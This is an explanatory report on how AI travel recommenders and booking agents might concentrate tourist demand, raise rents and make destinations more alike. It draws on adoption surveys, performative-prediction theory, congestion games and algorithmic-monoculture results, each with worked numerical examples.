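# How individually reasonable AI travel recommendations can add up to crowding, higher rents and more similar destinations

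## From one traveller's recommendation to a neighborhood effect

AI travel recommendations are suggestions about where to go, stay, eat or spend an afternoon that come from a computer system rather than a guidebook, travel agent or friend. People get them from map apps, booking sites and, increasingly, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The usual complaint about them is poor quality, and it is a fair one. Stacker's *Survey* (2026) reports on a study by the travel company Greetwell, which found that one in six travellers who used AI were recommended a place, tour or activity that did not exist.

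Good advice can also cause problems when many people follow it. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a visitor that a certain street has the best small restaurants in the city, and the visitor has a fine evening there. If several thousand people get the same answer that month, the street fills up, the regulars can't find a table, and the owner of a flat upstairs may notice that tourists pay more than tenants. None of the travellers acted unreasonably. Economists call the harm to the regulars an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the choice.

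Navigation apps offer a precedent. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) points out that their directions make sense for each driver but may create chaos when they send too many drivers down the same roads. The analogy is limited because a traffic jam clears in hours and the app receives data on the slower traffic within minutes, whereas a tenant does not get back a lease that the landlord declines to renew.

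In this report, a recommender is any system that ranks or selects options for a user, from a map app to a chatbot. An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers travel questions. A booking agent chooses and books for the user. Each tends to leave the traveller less to do than the last. A map app may show forty restaurants, an assistant may name four, and a booking agent reserves one.

### The five links

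The route from a single recommendation to a changed neighborhood runs like this:

1. An AI system recommends a place.
2. Some of the people who receive the recommendation follow it.
3. Visits shift toward that place and away from others.
4. Shops, landlords and residents respond to the new pattern of visits.
5. The new visits, and the reviews they generate, feed later recommendations.

The chain can break at any of these points. People may ignore the advice, and if the adoption rate (the share of choices in which they follow it) is low, the city stays more or less as it was. They may also follow it to places where they were going anyway, which leaves the pattern of visits unchanged. Even a real shift in visits may change little if it fades before anyone signs a new lease. Landlords respond in large part by offering short-term rentals, which are homes that owners let to visitors for days or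 weeks, typically through a platform such as Airbnb. Where the law forbids such lets, landlords have to respond in some other way.

Visits can also influence later recommendations, creating a feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a cycle in which companies train recommenders on users' choices and the recommenders then influence the next choices, which can continue indefinitely. With chatbots, the loop probably runs through the web. Mellers (2025), in *How to use AI to guide your holiday plans*, writes that these systems learn from what is most visible online, such as reviews, blogs and hashtags, and a busy place produces more of all three.

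People fear that the result will be overtourism, where a place gets more visitors than it can take without harm to residents, the environment or the visit itself. Mellers's examples are Mallorca, where locals demand limits on flights and holiday rentals, and Venice, which introduced a fee for day-trippers. Overtourism developed in both places without chatbots. Any effect of AI adds to the effects of cheap flights, social media and booking platforms, and researchers have to separate it from them to measure it.

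### A thousand visitors, ten districts

Suppose a city has ten equally good districts and 1,000 visitors who spread themselves evenly, 100 to each. Then 10% of the visitors, or 100 people, start following an assistant that always names the same district. The other 900 still spread out evenly, 90 to a district, so the named district receives 90 + 100 = 190 visitors and each of the other nine receives 90.

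City-wide demand has not changed, so a tourist office that counted only arrivals would see no change. Yet one district's share of the visitors has gone from 10% to 19%, and 90 extra people are using its cafés, pavements and buses. (Ten of the hundred followers would have come anyway.) Nobody got bad advice, since the districts were equally good to begin with.

With *K* equal districts and an adoption rate of *a*, visits to the named district grow by a factor of 1 + *a*(*K* − 1). With ten districts and 2% adoption, the named district gains only 18%. But if the same city is divided into 100 equal streets, adoption stays at 10%, and the assistant names one street, that street's visitors rise from 10 to 109. The proportional increase is larger for smaller places, so if these effects exist, they should appear on a street or at a single restaurant well before they appear in a city's statistics.

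The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the assistant always gives the same answer. If it divided its followers equally among five districts, each of those would get 110 visitors, and if it divided them among all ten, each would get 100 again. The example also leaves out prices and queues, which in a real city would drive some people elsewhere. Only audits can show how repetitive assistants' answers actually are.

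### How many travellers ask an AI

Surveys from 2026 disagree widely on how many travellers use AI, and much of the disagreement comes from what they ask. The highest figure comes from the travel research firm Phocuswright, whose *The fastest shift in travel behavior just became the default* (2026) found that 56% of active US travellers had used AI for planning, booking or help at the destination on at least one trip in the past 12 months. That was up from 33% in the first half of 2025 and 43% in the second. Even a traveller who asked AI only one question, such as how much to tip in Lisbon, would presumably count.

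The figure falls by more than half when travellers are asked a narrower question. *Flight or fold* (2026), from the consultancy Deloitte, reports an April survey that asked 1,808 American summer travellers which sources they use for travel inspiration and information. Generative AI was named by 25%, up from 15% a year earlier, with millennials at 36% and baby boomers at 9%. Deloitte's later survey of holiday-season travel found that growth had slowed slightly but continued across generations. AARP (2026), the association for older people, found that use of AI tools for travel planning among Americans over 50 rose from 8% to 16% in a year.

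Britain shows how much wording and sampling can change the figures. Hospitality Net's *UK Travelers Lead Europe in Using AI and Social Media* (2026) reports a finding by the research firm MMGY Travel Intelligence that 52% of UK travellers use AI tools to support travel planning, up from 40% in 2025. *Rising number of young people using AI to plan vacations* (Southan, 2025) gives a figure of 8%, also for 2025, from the travel trade association ABTA, but this counts people who use AI to inspire their trips. Companies that sell AI travel tools naturally prefer the broader sort of question. *New research reveals travelers are two years ahead of the travel industry*, a press release from one such company, Mindtrip, reports that 54% of travellers already plan with AI and 75% intend to, though the first figure is close to Phocuswright's.

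Most of the figures on booking measure willingness to use AI. In Phocuswright's *The AI sure hits its stride* (2026), 40% of travellers would let an AI assistant handle their flight and hotel bookings, and 44% would book directly inside an AI platform. *Gen Z drives AI adoption in travel bookings* (Siriporn, 2026) cites a finding from the WTM Global Travel Report, produced by the travel industry's trade fair, that over half of Gen Z travellers trust AI for booking. This willingness is tentative, as ABTA's figures show. In 2025 it found that 38% of people were confident "to some degree" about letting AI book a holiday, but the BBC's *More holidaymakers using AI to plan trips* reports that fewer than a fifth of the 2,000 people in ABTA's survey would be happy to hand over the planning or booking.

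Data on what people actually do are scarcer. *Air and hotel order values gain 10% in Q3 as bookings stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 86% of the travel companies that work with the advertising firm Criteo had logged at least one booking through ChatGPT, up from 71% in April. One booking is enough for a company to count, so the figure shows how widespread these bookings are among Criteo's travel clients but almost nothing about how many there are.

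The closest thing to an adoption rate comes from Deloitte, which asked generative AI users whether they had acted on the tools' travel advice. Between 33% and 54%, depending on the category and survey year, said they had visited or booked something a tool recommended. Since 25% of summer travellers use the tools, very roughly 8% to 14% of summer travellers have acted on AI advice in a given category. The 10% in the worked example is therefore plausible but high, because Deloitte's figure includes people who took one restaurant tip and ignored nine others, and those who followed a recommendation went to many different places. The generative AI users in the survey also used an average of 2.5 different types of AI travel tool.

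### What agents now do on their own

Booking agents could raise the adoption rate by removing the step where a person looks over a list and picks something else. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, from July 2025, described an agent that could plan and book travel itineraries. Cheaper agents that act unprompted followed in autumn 2026.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, at first only for adults in the United States. Muse can book travel, and Meta says it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for the user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI released its rival product, Dots, the same month to subscribers on a $100-a-month plan, and extended it to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for an instruction, within the accounts the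 user has connected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

The user still has a say in some of this. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. A hotel booking could work the same way. But approving the one hotel an agent has found gives the user less choice than picking from thirty, and most people will probably say yes most of the time. If so, how the agent chooses will matter much more than how an assistant worded its recommendations.

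### Three harms that can come apart

Concentrated demand, higher rents and increasingly similar destinations can each happen without the others, and each needs its own evidence. People who worry about AI and tourism tend to conflate them.

Demand becomes concentrated when visits gather in fewer places. This shows up quickly in counts of people, queues and sales, and it can reverse just as quickly when the advice changes. Some businesses benefit, since restaurants in the recommended district sell more dinners. The choice of measure matters because the Gini coefficient, which researchers often use, can make a large local increase look small. It is 0 when visits are spread evenly and approaches 1 when almost all of them go to a few places. In the ten-district example, it rises only from 0 to 0.09, although one district receives nearly twice its usual crowd.

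Higher rents also depend on decisions by property owners, which take months or years. Day-trippers and hotel guests may crowd a neighborhood without raising its rents. On the usual account, rents rise when owners let homes to visitors instead of tenants, or when buyers bid for flats because they expect this to happen. To show that AI contributed, a study would need evidence that recommendations changed where visitors sleep and that landlords responded.

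Destinations become more alike when the same kinds of brunch cafés and luggage stores replace hardware shops and cobblers in one district after another. Showing this requires records of which businesses open and close in many places over years. Destinations can become more alike even if no single place is crowded. An assistant that sent visitors evenly to all ten districts of a city would end the concentration of visitors but might still give every district the same kind of visitor economy, so fixing one of these harms can make another worse.

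### Which evidence bears on which link

No study has yet traced an AI recommendation through to higher rents or a closed shop. The evidence is partial and comes from different methods. In audits, researchers ask assistants many questions and count the places named in the answers, which shows what the systems recommend. In choice experiments, researchers give booking agents a set of hotels or flights and vary the price, rating or order to see how the agents choose. Neither method can show whether the AI's output changed where anyone travelled.

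The best evidence on how recommendations affect what people do comes from experiments that give different recommendations to different groups and compare their behaviour. Pedreschi and colleagues rate such controlled studies highly for establishing cause, but note that they are hard to run without access to a platform's users. Field studies of older kinds of advice, such as ratings and guidebooks, help to fill the gap. Natural experiments, in which a new law or a sudden change in tourism affects only some places, can show how landlords, shops and residents respond. Most of that work isn't about AI, but it still applies because a landlord choosing between a tenant and weekend guests has little reason to care who recommended the area to the guests.

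The effect of visits on later recommendations has the weakest direct evidence, and most of what researchers know about it comes from mathematical theory and simulations. Researchers can simulate the loop many times and vary one factor at a time, but simulations rely on strong assumptions about how people behave. To study the loop with real data, they would need to know what the system recommended in each round, how users reacted, and how the company then retrained the system on their choices. Pedreschi and colleagues found that existing datasets typically contain only the users' choices, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their systems.

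## Theory: recommendations that change what they predict

A recommender ranks options by predicting what people will choose or enjoy. People then act on the ranking, which changes the behaviour the system was trying to predict. Economists argued about this problem long before recommenders existed. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern dismissed economic forecasting in 1928 because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true.

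Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the share of visitors who will go to the harbour on Saturday. If it forecasts 20%, then 40% go, and if it forecasts 90%, only 70% go. As long as a slight change in the forecast never makes the share who go jump, some forecast between 20% and 90% must come exactly true.

### A model that helps to produce its own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning, where the standard theory assumes that a model cannot affect the source of its data. They write θ for the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Once a company deploys the model, people respond to it, and D(θ) is the resulting distribution of data, such as which travellers visit which places. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a single data point z. The performative risk is the model's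 average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The model appears twice on the right-hand side because changing it alters people's behaviour as well as the predictions. Companies rarely know in advance how people will respond, so they deploy a model, collect new data, retrain on those data, and repeat. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged because it already fits the data it produces. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk.

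The two can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to travellers. Suppose a recommender predicts whether museum lovers will spend the afternoon in the old town. Without advice, 70% of them would. But a higher prediction moves the old town up the ranking, so for every ten percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the share who go rises by two points. The first model predicts 70%, and 74% go. The company retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and 74.8% go. With further retraining, the predictions approach the stable point of 75%, where prediction and behaviour agree.

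Yet a prediction of about 83% would have a smaller average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though only about 77% of museum lovers would then go. The exaggerated prediction makes their behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A company that can steer can improve its accuracy by changing its customers' behaviour as well as by learning about it.

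### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the best-fitting model. When γ is large, even a small departure from the best fit raises the loss substantially, so only a narrow range of models fits the data well. β describes how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so move the best fit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the old-town example that factor is 0.2, so the predictions are 5 points from the stable value, then 1, then 0.2.

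The condition determines whether a city's feedback loop is guaranteed to die out. Below the threshold, the first model has no lasting effect, so two identical cities that start with very different recommenders end up with the same one. Above it, this is no longer guaranteed, and retraining can cycle through models without settling on one.

Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in what people do. Suppose an app forecasts how full a small beach will be, and everyone goes if the forecast is below one half, but otherwise nobody does. If the company retrains the model each night on that day's data, its forecasts will alternate between full and empty forever. This example, adapted from another in Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable point.

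Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above the threshold, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a company can avoid this difficulty by picking at random among its successive models. If its learning method does about as well over time as the best single model would have done in hindsight, the mixture is stable on average, however people respond.

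They guarantee a property of the models, though, and the crowd can behave quite differently. Farina and Perdomo apply their method to the jumping example by fitting each model to all past data instead of only the latest. At the beach, the forecasts would then approach one half. But everyone still comes when the forecast is slightly below one half, and nobody comes when it is one half or more, so the beach keeps swinging between packed and empty.

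Even if retraining settles down, the result may not be good. Under some further assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that the limit on this distance can be too loose to rule anything out, and they construct a case in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk. If the sensitivity is three quarters of the threshold in their example, each round shrinks the model's parameter by a quarter, moving it toward zero, the worst value available. The company would see nothing wrong, because at zero no other model fits the current data better.

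### Old advice that lingers

The basic theory assumes that people react only to the model now in use. Travel advice tends to have longer effects, since reviews stay online and a district keeps its reputation after the recommender stops promoting it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) allows for such lasting effects by letting the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. In one version, each round's data are a blend of the last round's data and the response to the latest model, so the influence of any past model fades gradually. In another, some groups hear about changes late and respond to an older model.

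Memory can make the loop less stable. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each round multiplies any change by 2ε. At ε = 0.6, a disturbance grows by 20% a round, whereas it would shrink by 40% a round if only the prediction mattered. With memory, disturbances die out only if ε is below ½, rather than below 1.

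The definition of stability also changes. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, users must have stopped adapting, and the model in use must be the best one for the data they then produce. One remedy that Brown and colleagues study is to retrain the model only after users' behaviour has settled, which could take a long time in tourism.

### Two districts with feedback

A simpler model makes it possible to ask whether feedback concentrates visitors. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, supposes that the average outcome for an item x is

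s(x) + β(x) f(x)

where f(x) is the model's prediction, s(x) is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and β(x) is the strength of feedback. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the convergence condition.) Hardt's example is a video platform, where s might reflect a video's quality and f its predicted watch time. For a city, x can be a district, s its own appeal, and f the number of visits the recommender predicts. If β is 0.5, every extra predicted visit causes half a real one.

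Retraining replaces the old prediction with the latest outcome. If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at s/(1 − β).

Suppose two districts have appeal of 0.6 and 0.4 thousand visits a week, and both have feedback of 0.5. If the recommender initially predicts no visits, visits to the first district go from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05 and eventually settle at 1.2. Visits to the second settle at 0.8. Both have doubled, which residents would notice, but the ratio is still 3 to 2, so uniform feedback has not shifted demand toward the more popular district.

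Now suppose feedback is 0.5 in the first district but only 0.2 in the second. The first again settles at 1.2, and the second settles at 0.5. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.4, and the first district's share of visits rises from 60% to about 71%, although neither district's own appeal has changed.

Feedback could easily differ between districts. A district that attracts millennials probably has more visitors who follow AI advice than one that attracts baby boomers, given the age gap in Deloitte's survey. An assistant that strongly influences only a few of a district's visitors has a weak effect on the district. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point with a calculation for a price-comparison website. In an online experiment, consistently ranking a site lower changed the traffic at the first position by up to 66%. They assume that the average effect is somewhat smaller, that 80% of referrals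 to the website come from Google, and that 70% of those come while the website is among the top two results. Google could then influence about 30% of the website's traffic.

The finding that uniform feedback preserves the ratio between districts also depends on letting total visits grow. In the example they doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a week, as if every recommendation created a new trip, but often a recommendation only moves a visitor from one district to another. Suppose the total stays at 1,000, and each district gains half a visit for every visit its prediction is above the average of the two, and loses half a visit for every visit below it. The districts then settle at 700 and 300, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, even though the same rule applies to both. Hardt's more general equations allow one item's outcome to depend on another's prediction in this way. Uniform feedback therefore preserves the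 ratio only if districts do not compete for the same visitors, and districts in the same city usually compete.

### Advice that defeats itself

When β is above 0, advice is self-fulfilling, because predicting that a place will be popular makes it more popular. When β is below 0, advice is self-negating, as in Hardt's example of drivers jamming the route that an app recommends as clear. A published crowd forecast can also be self-negating, since people who hear that a viewpoint will be busy may go elsewhere.

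Suppose 900 people would visit the viewpoint without a forecast, and every two people in the forecast deter one visitor, so β is −0.5. The app first forecasts 900, and only 450 come. The retrained model forecasts 450, and 675 come. With further retraining, attendance goes to 563, 619, 591 and so on, in smaller and smaller swings, until it settles at 600. Self-negating feedback has reduced the crowd by a third, though some of the forecasts along the way were inaccurate.

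If feedback is stronger, the swings do not die out. With β at −1, a forecast of 900 would keep everyone at home, the next forecast of 0 would bring all 900 back, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. When β is below −1, the swings grow. With 1,100 potential visitors and β at −1.2, the balance is 500 visitors, but a first forecast of 550 leads to 440 visitors, then 572, then 414.

A real recommendation probably both attracts people who had not heard of a place and puts off some who dislike queues, and β is the net effect. β may well change sign as the place fills up, because the harm from crowding grows with the number of people who follow the same adviser.

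### Where the list ends

In Hardt's model, outcomes change smoothly with predictions, but many recommenders show only a short list. This can concentrate demand on the listed places even when those left out are almost as good.

In a simple example, six streets would attract 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90 visitors a day without recommendations. The recommender lists the three with the highest predictions. Feedback is 0.5 for a street on the list and zero for a street off it. The listed streets settle at 200, 196 and 192 visitors, while the others stay at 94, 92 and 90. The gap between third and fourth place grows from two visitors a day to 98, and the top three streets' share of visits rises from 52% to 68%.

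Mistakes in the list can also survive retraining. If roadworks closed the three best streets while the company was collecting its first data, the list would contain the three weakest. These would then attract 188, 184 and 180 visitors, more than the 100, 98 and 96 on the better streets after they reopened, so retraining would produce the same list. Retraining would likewise preserve any of the 20 possible lists of three streets in this example, so early luck could determine which streets tourists visit for years. Occasionally recommending an unlisted street would not fix this unless the company also accounted for the extra visitors a street gets from being on the list.

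Position within a list also matters. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study in which moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 21%. Clicking takes less effort than crossing a city, so the effect on where people go is probably smaller. In simulated shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that one recommender, LightGCN, suggested only the 20 most popular items, and purchases dropped steeply after the 20th. Another, NeuMF, left the overall distribution of purchases across items largely unchanged. Simulations of whole cities are a better guide to how retraining would affect visits.

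Cut-offs are also a problem for the theory, because they make people's responses change abruptly. Farina and Perdomo give a real example from Wisconsin, where public schools offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, and actual graduation rates jump at that level. If a recommendation list shows only three restaurants, one that slips from third to fourth place could see a similarly abrupt change in its number of customers.

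### How far Hardt's good news applies

Earlier theory gave more cause for concern. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) identified conditions under which repeated exposure keeps reinforcing a user's interests until they degenerate. Hardt's main result, by contrast, is that retraining eventually settles on quality, even if 90% of a click reflects where the platform displays an item and only 10% reflects its quality.

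The formula explains why. If s is 10% of quality and β is 0.9, then s/(1 − β) equals quality exactly. But each retraining removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the original error takes 22 rounds, or almost two years with monthly retraining. In that time, a landlord could end a lease because of visitors sent by a mistaken ranking.

When β is 1 or more, Hardt's model needs regularization, a penalty that pulls predictions toward zero. With a penalty of strength δ, the predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − β), as long as β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. Regularization also reduces the effect of unequal feedback. In the two-district example with feedback of 0.5 and 0.2, setting δ to 1 lowers the ratio of visits from 2.4 to 1.8. However, the model then predicts only half of the visits each district gets. This doesn't matter if the company needs only a ranking, but an analyst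 who checked the forecasts would want to remove the penalty. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding regularization to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

Hardt's alternative is to rescale the predictions after each round so that only their relative sizes count. This recovers the relative sizes of the stable signal no matter how strong the positive feedback is. The proof assumes that feedback does not itself change those relative sizes, which holds when β is the same everywhere. The assumption fails when feedback differs between districts, which is also when concentration is most likely.

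The signal s must also remain independent of the recommender. Hardt lets s change over time for outside reasons, and the predictions still converge if s settles. But a district's appeal may depend on its earlier visitors. If the crowds a recommender sends drive out the bakery that made a street worth visiting, the recommender has changed s, and retraining has no independent signal to recover.

A similar doubt applies to assistants that learn from text. Hardt models a developer who trains each new language model on a mixture of fresh data and the previous model's output. If 20% of the mixture is fresh, the initial error halves in about three rounds. If the developer also keeps all earlier data, and the starting pool is as large as one round's additions, halving the error takes about 45 rounds. Both results assume that fresh data is independent of the model. Fresh travel reviews are not fully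 independent, because some reviewers visited places that an assistant recommended.

In Hardt's basic model, a company could measure its own feedback from three successive sets of predictions. If the predictions for a district go from 600 to 900 to 1,050 without regularization, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5. The calculation fails if the district's appeal or the feedback changes between rounds. Because tourism is seasonal, the company would have to separate the effect of its model from seasonal changes.

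### Accurate predictions, bad outcomes

A stable point minimizes prediction error on the data it produces. The definitions of stable and optimal points don't include rents, noise or visitors' enjoyment unless someone adds these to the loss.

An accurate prediction model can still lead to harmful decisions. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they do not receive the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited from it. They die sooner without it, and the model still accurately distinguishes them from patients with slower-growing tumours.

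A recommender could get the same kind of false credit if it predicts that a street will be the busiest in the city and then draws the crowd there by listing it first. Conversely, a crowd forecast can look wrong because it persuaded people to stay away.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted probabilities match reality both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes and is useless for treatment decisions. Similarly, if a travel recommender's forecasts of how many people visit each district were right before launch and, without retraining, stayed right afterwards, the recommender would have had no net effect on those numbers.

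## Theory: many travellers with the same adviser

Recommendations can do harm within an afternoon, before any company retrains its model, because places have limited room. Economists analyse such problems as congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each player chooses among shared resources, such as roads or beaches, and the benefit of choosing one depends on how many others choose it. Rosenthal proved that these games always have a Nash equilibrium in which each player settles on one choice and nobody can do better by switching alone. If players switch one at a time, each to an option that is better for them, they eventually reach such an equilibrium. But their total benefit there can be much lower than it would be if they had made different choices.

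### An afternoon in the old town

A city has 1,000 visitors for the afternoon. The old town is worth 10 − *n*/100 to each of its *n* visitors, so it is worth almost 10 when nearly empty and nothing when all 1,000 go. Another district is worth 5, however many people go there. The visitors' total value is

*n*(10 − *n*/100) + 5(1,000 − *n*)

An assistant that ignores crowding compares 10 with 5 and sends everyone to the old town, for a total of 0. With live crowd data, it could recommend the best current option to each visitor. It would recommend the old town until 500 people were there. Both districts would then be worth 5, and the total would be 5,000.

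That is far better than 0, but the visitors would get exactly the same if the old town did not exist, because crowding has cancelled out its whole advantage. The 400th visitor, for instance, gains 1 by choosing the old town but makes it worse by 0.01 for each of the 399 people already there, so advice that was right for that visitor lowered the total by about 3.

An assistant that maximized the visitors' total would send only 250 people to the old town. They would get 7.5 each and the other 750 would get 5 each, for a total of 5,625. A quarter of the visitors would do better than with the assistant that uses crowd data to find each person's best option, and nobody would do worse.

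Now suppose each old-town visitor also costs residents 2 in noise, litter and queues. The best number falls to 150.

| What the assistant does | Old-town visitors | Value to each of them | Visitors' total | Total after residents' costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores crowding | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Names each visitor's best current option | 500 | 5 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Maximizes visitors' total | 250 | 7.5 | 5,625 | 5,125 |
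| Also counts residents' costs | 150 | 8.5 | 5,525 | 5,225 |

Crowd data therefore prevent only the worst mistake. To reduce the number of visitors to 250, the assistant must also stop giving each user the individually best answer. Even then, it has no reason to go down to 150, because that would leave visitors worse off by 100, and the residents who would gain 200 are not its users. A city could reach 150 by charging an entry fee of 3.5, which is the harm that one more visitor would do at that point (1.5 to other visitors and 2 to residents).

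Economists measure this kind of waste by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. In the example, it is 5,625/5,000, or 1.125. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) cites a proof that selfish choices increase total travel time by at most a third on roads where delays rise in a straight line with traffic. This limit applies only to people who respond to crowding. Visitors who follow an assistant that ignores crowding are not at an equilibrium, so the limit does not cover them. It also leaves out residents, and including them raises the ratio in the example to 1.31.

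### Guessing how many others will come

Often nobody knows how crowded a place will be, so everyone has to guess. The economist W. Brian Arthur based a famous puzzle on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a version in which 100 people decide separately each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

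People can make different forecasts from the same attendance record. If 35 people came last week, someone who expects 35 again will go, while someone who expects a reversal to 65 will stay at home. Arthur simulated 100 people, gave each a random handful of such forecasting rules, and had them follow whichever of their rules had been most accurate. Average attendance always settled at 60, although the people who went kept changing.

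This works only because the forecasts differ. Arthur doesn't spell out what would happen if all 100 people had the same set of rules, but they would all rely on the same rule, and the bar would be either full or empty, like the small beach whose visitors all follow one app's forecast.

Smarter forecasters don't necessarily help. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that agents built on language models coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines in a game of this kind. Experience helps more. In the laboratory experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information made outcomes worse at first, but people adjusted and eventually did better than with no information. A tourist in town for a weekend doesn't have time to adjust in this way, unlike an office worker who picks a lunch place every day.

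### When a better list leaves both travellers worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It can do harm even when nobody minds a crowd. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this in a model of hiring. Two firms each want one employee from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither knows exactly how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

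The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm hiring second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer no matter what the other does, even though the two firms would make better hires on average if both used humans.

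The firm that hires second bears the loss. With a shared list, it has to take the list's runner-up, but with its own evaluator it gets a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. Under the first condition, once the committee has hired its first choice, it should meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh rather than take its runner-up.

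The same thing can happen to two travellers looking at three guesthouses, each with one free room. The rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either traveller. A traveller's own research puts the best room first 57% of the time, and the assistant does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. The results are then:

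- If both travellers do their own research, each can expect a room worth 6.21.
- If one switches to the assistant, that traveller can expect 6.41 and the other 6.14.
- If the other then switches too, both can expect 6.19.

Switching was sensible for each of them, but both end up slightly worse off than when they started. The best room now stays empty 12.4% of the time, up from 11.6%.

These losses are small in most of the known examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, and in a case with three firms each firm's expected value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also show that sharing a list makes no difference under Plackett-Luce, another standard ranking model, and that a shared list works better than independent ones in one setting with 15 candidates.

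They left open how bad the loss could get. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms at equilibrium get at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. The proof assumes that no candidate has negative value and that each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. This bound still allows a lot of harm, though nothing suggests that travel comes close to losing half.

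The hiring model fits travel best where one customer's booking prevents another's, as with a guesthouse room or the last table at a restaurant, and fits poorly for a street or a large museum. If there is ample room and nobody minds other visitors, both travellers can take the assistant's first choice, and a more accurate assistant is better for both. Travellers also differ in taste, whereas the firms in the model all place the same value on a given candidate, so an assistant that knows its users well should give them different lists.

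The harm comes from giving travellers the same list. If the assistant worked out a fresh ranking for each traveller in the guesthouse example, with the same accuracy but independent errors, each could expect 6.33, more than in any case where both use the same method. Randomly varying the wording or order of answers would bring only part of this improvement, since an assistant that misjudged a guesthouse because of misleading reviews would probably misjudge it for everyone. Researchers use booking agents to test how often current models make the same choices.

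### The case for sharing an adviser

A common adviser is also the only party able to coordinate travellers. An assistant that advises all 1,000 visitors can hold the old town to 250 people by sending one in four there, which no single visitor can do by staying away. To do this, it has to give different people different advice. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) notes that earlier work had found public information, such as road signs, inefficient for managing traffic, and therefore studies private messages to individual drivers.

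Coordination of this kind already works in New York, where a central algorithm matches eighth-grade students to high school programs. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if the city recommended every suitable program to every eligible student. Acceptance rates dropped steeply, even when the city had told students that their chance of admission was at least 99%. The researchers therefore capped how many students would be recommended each program.

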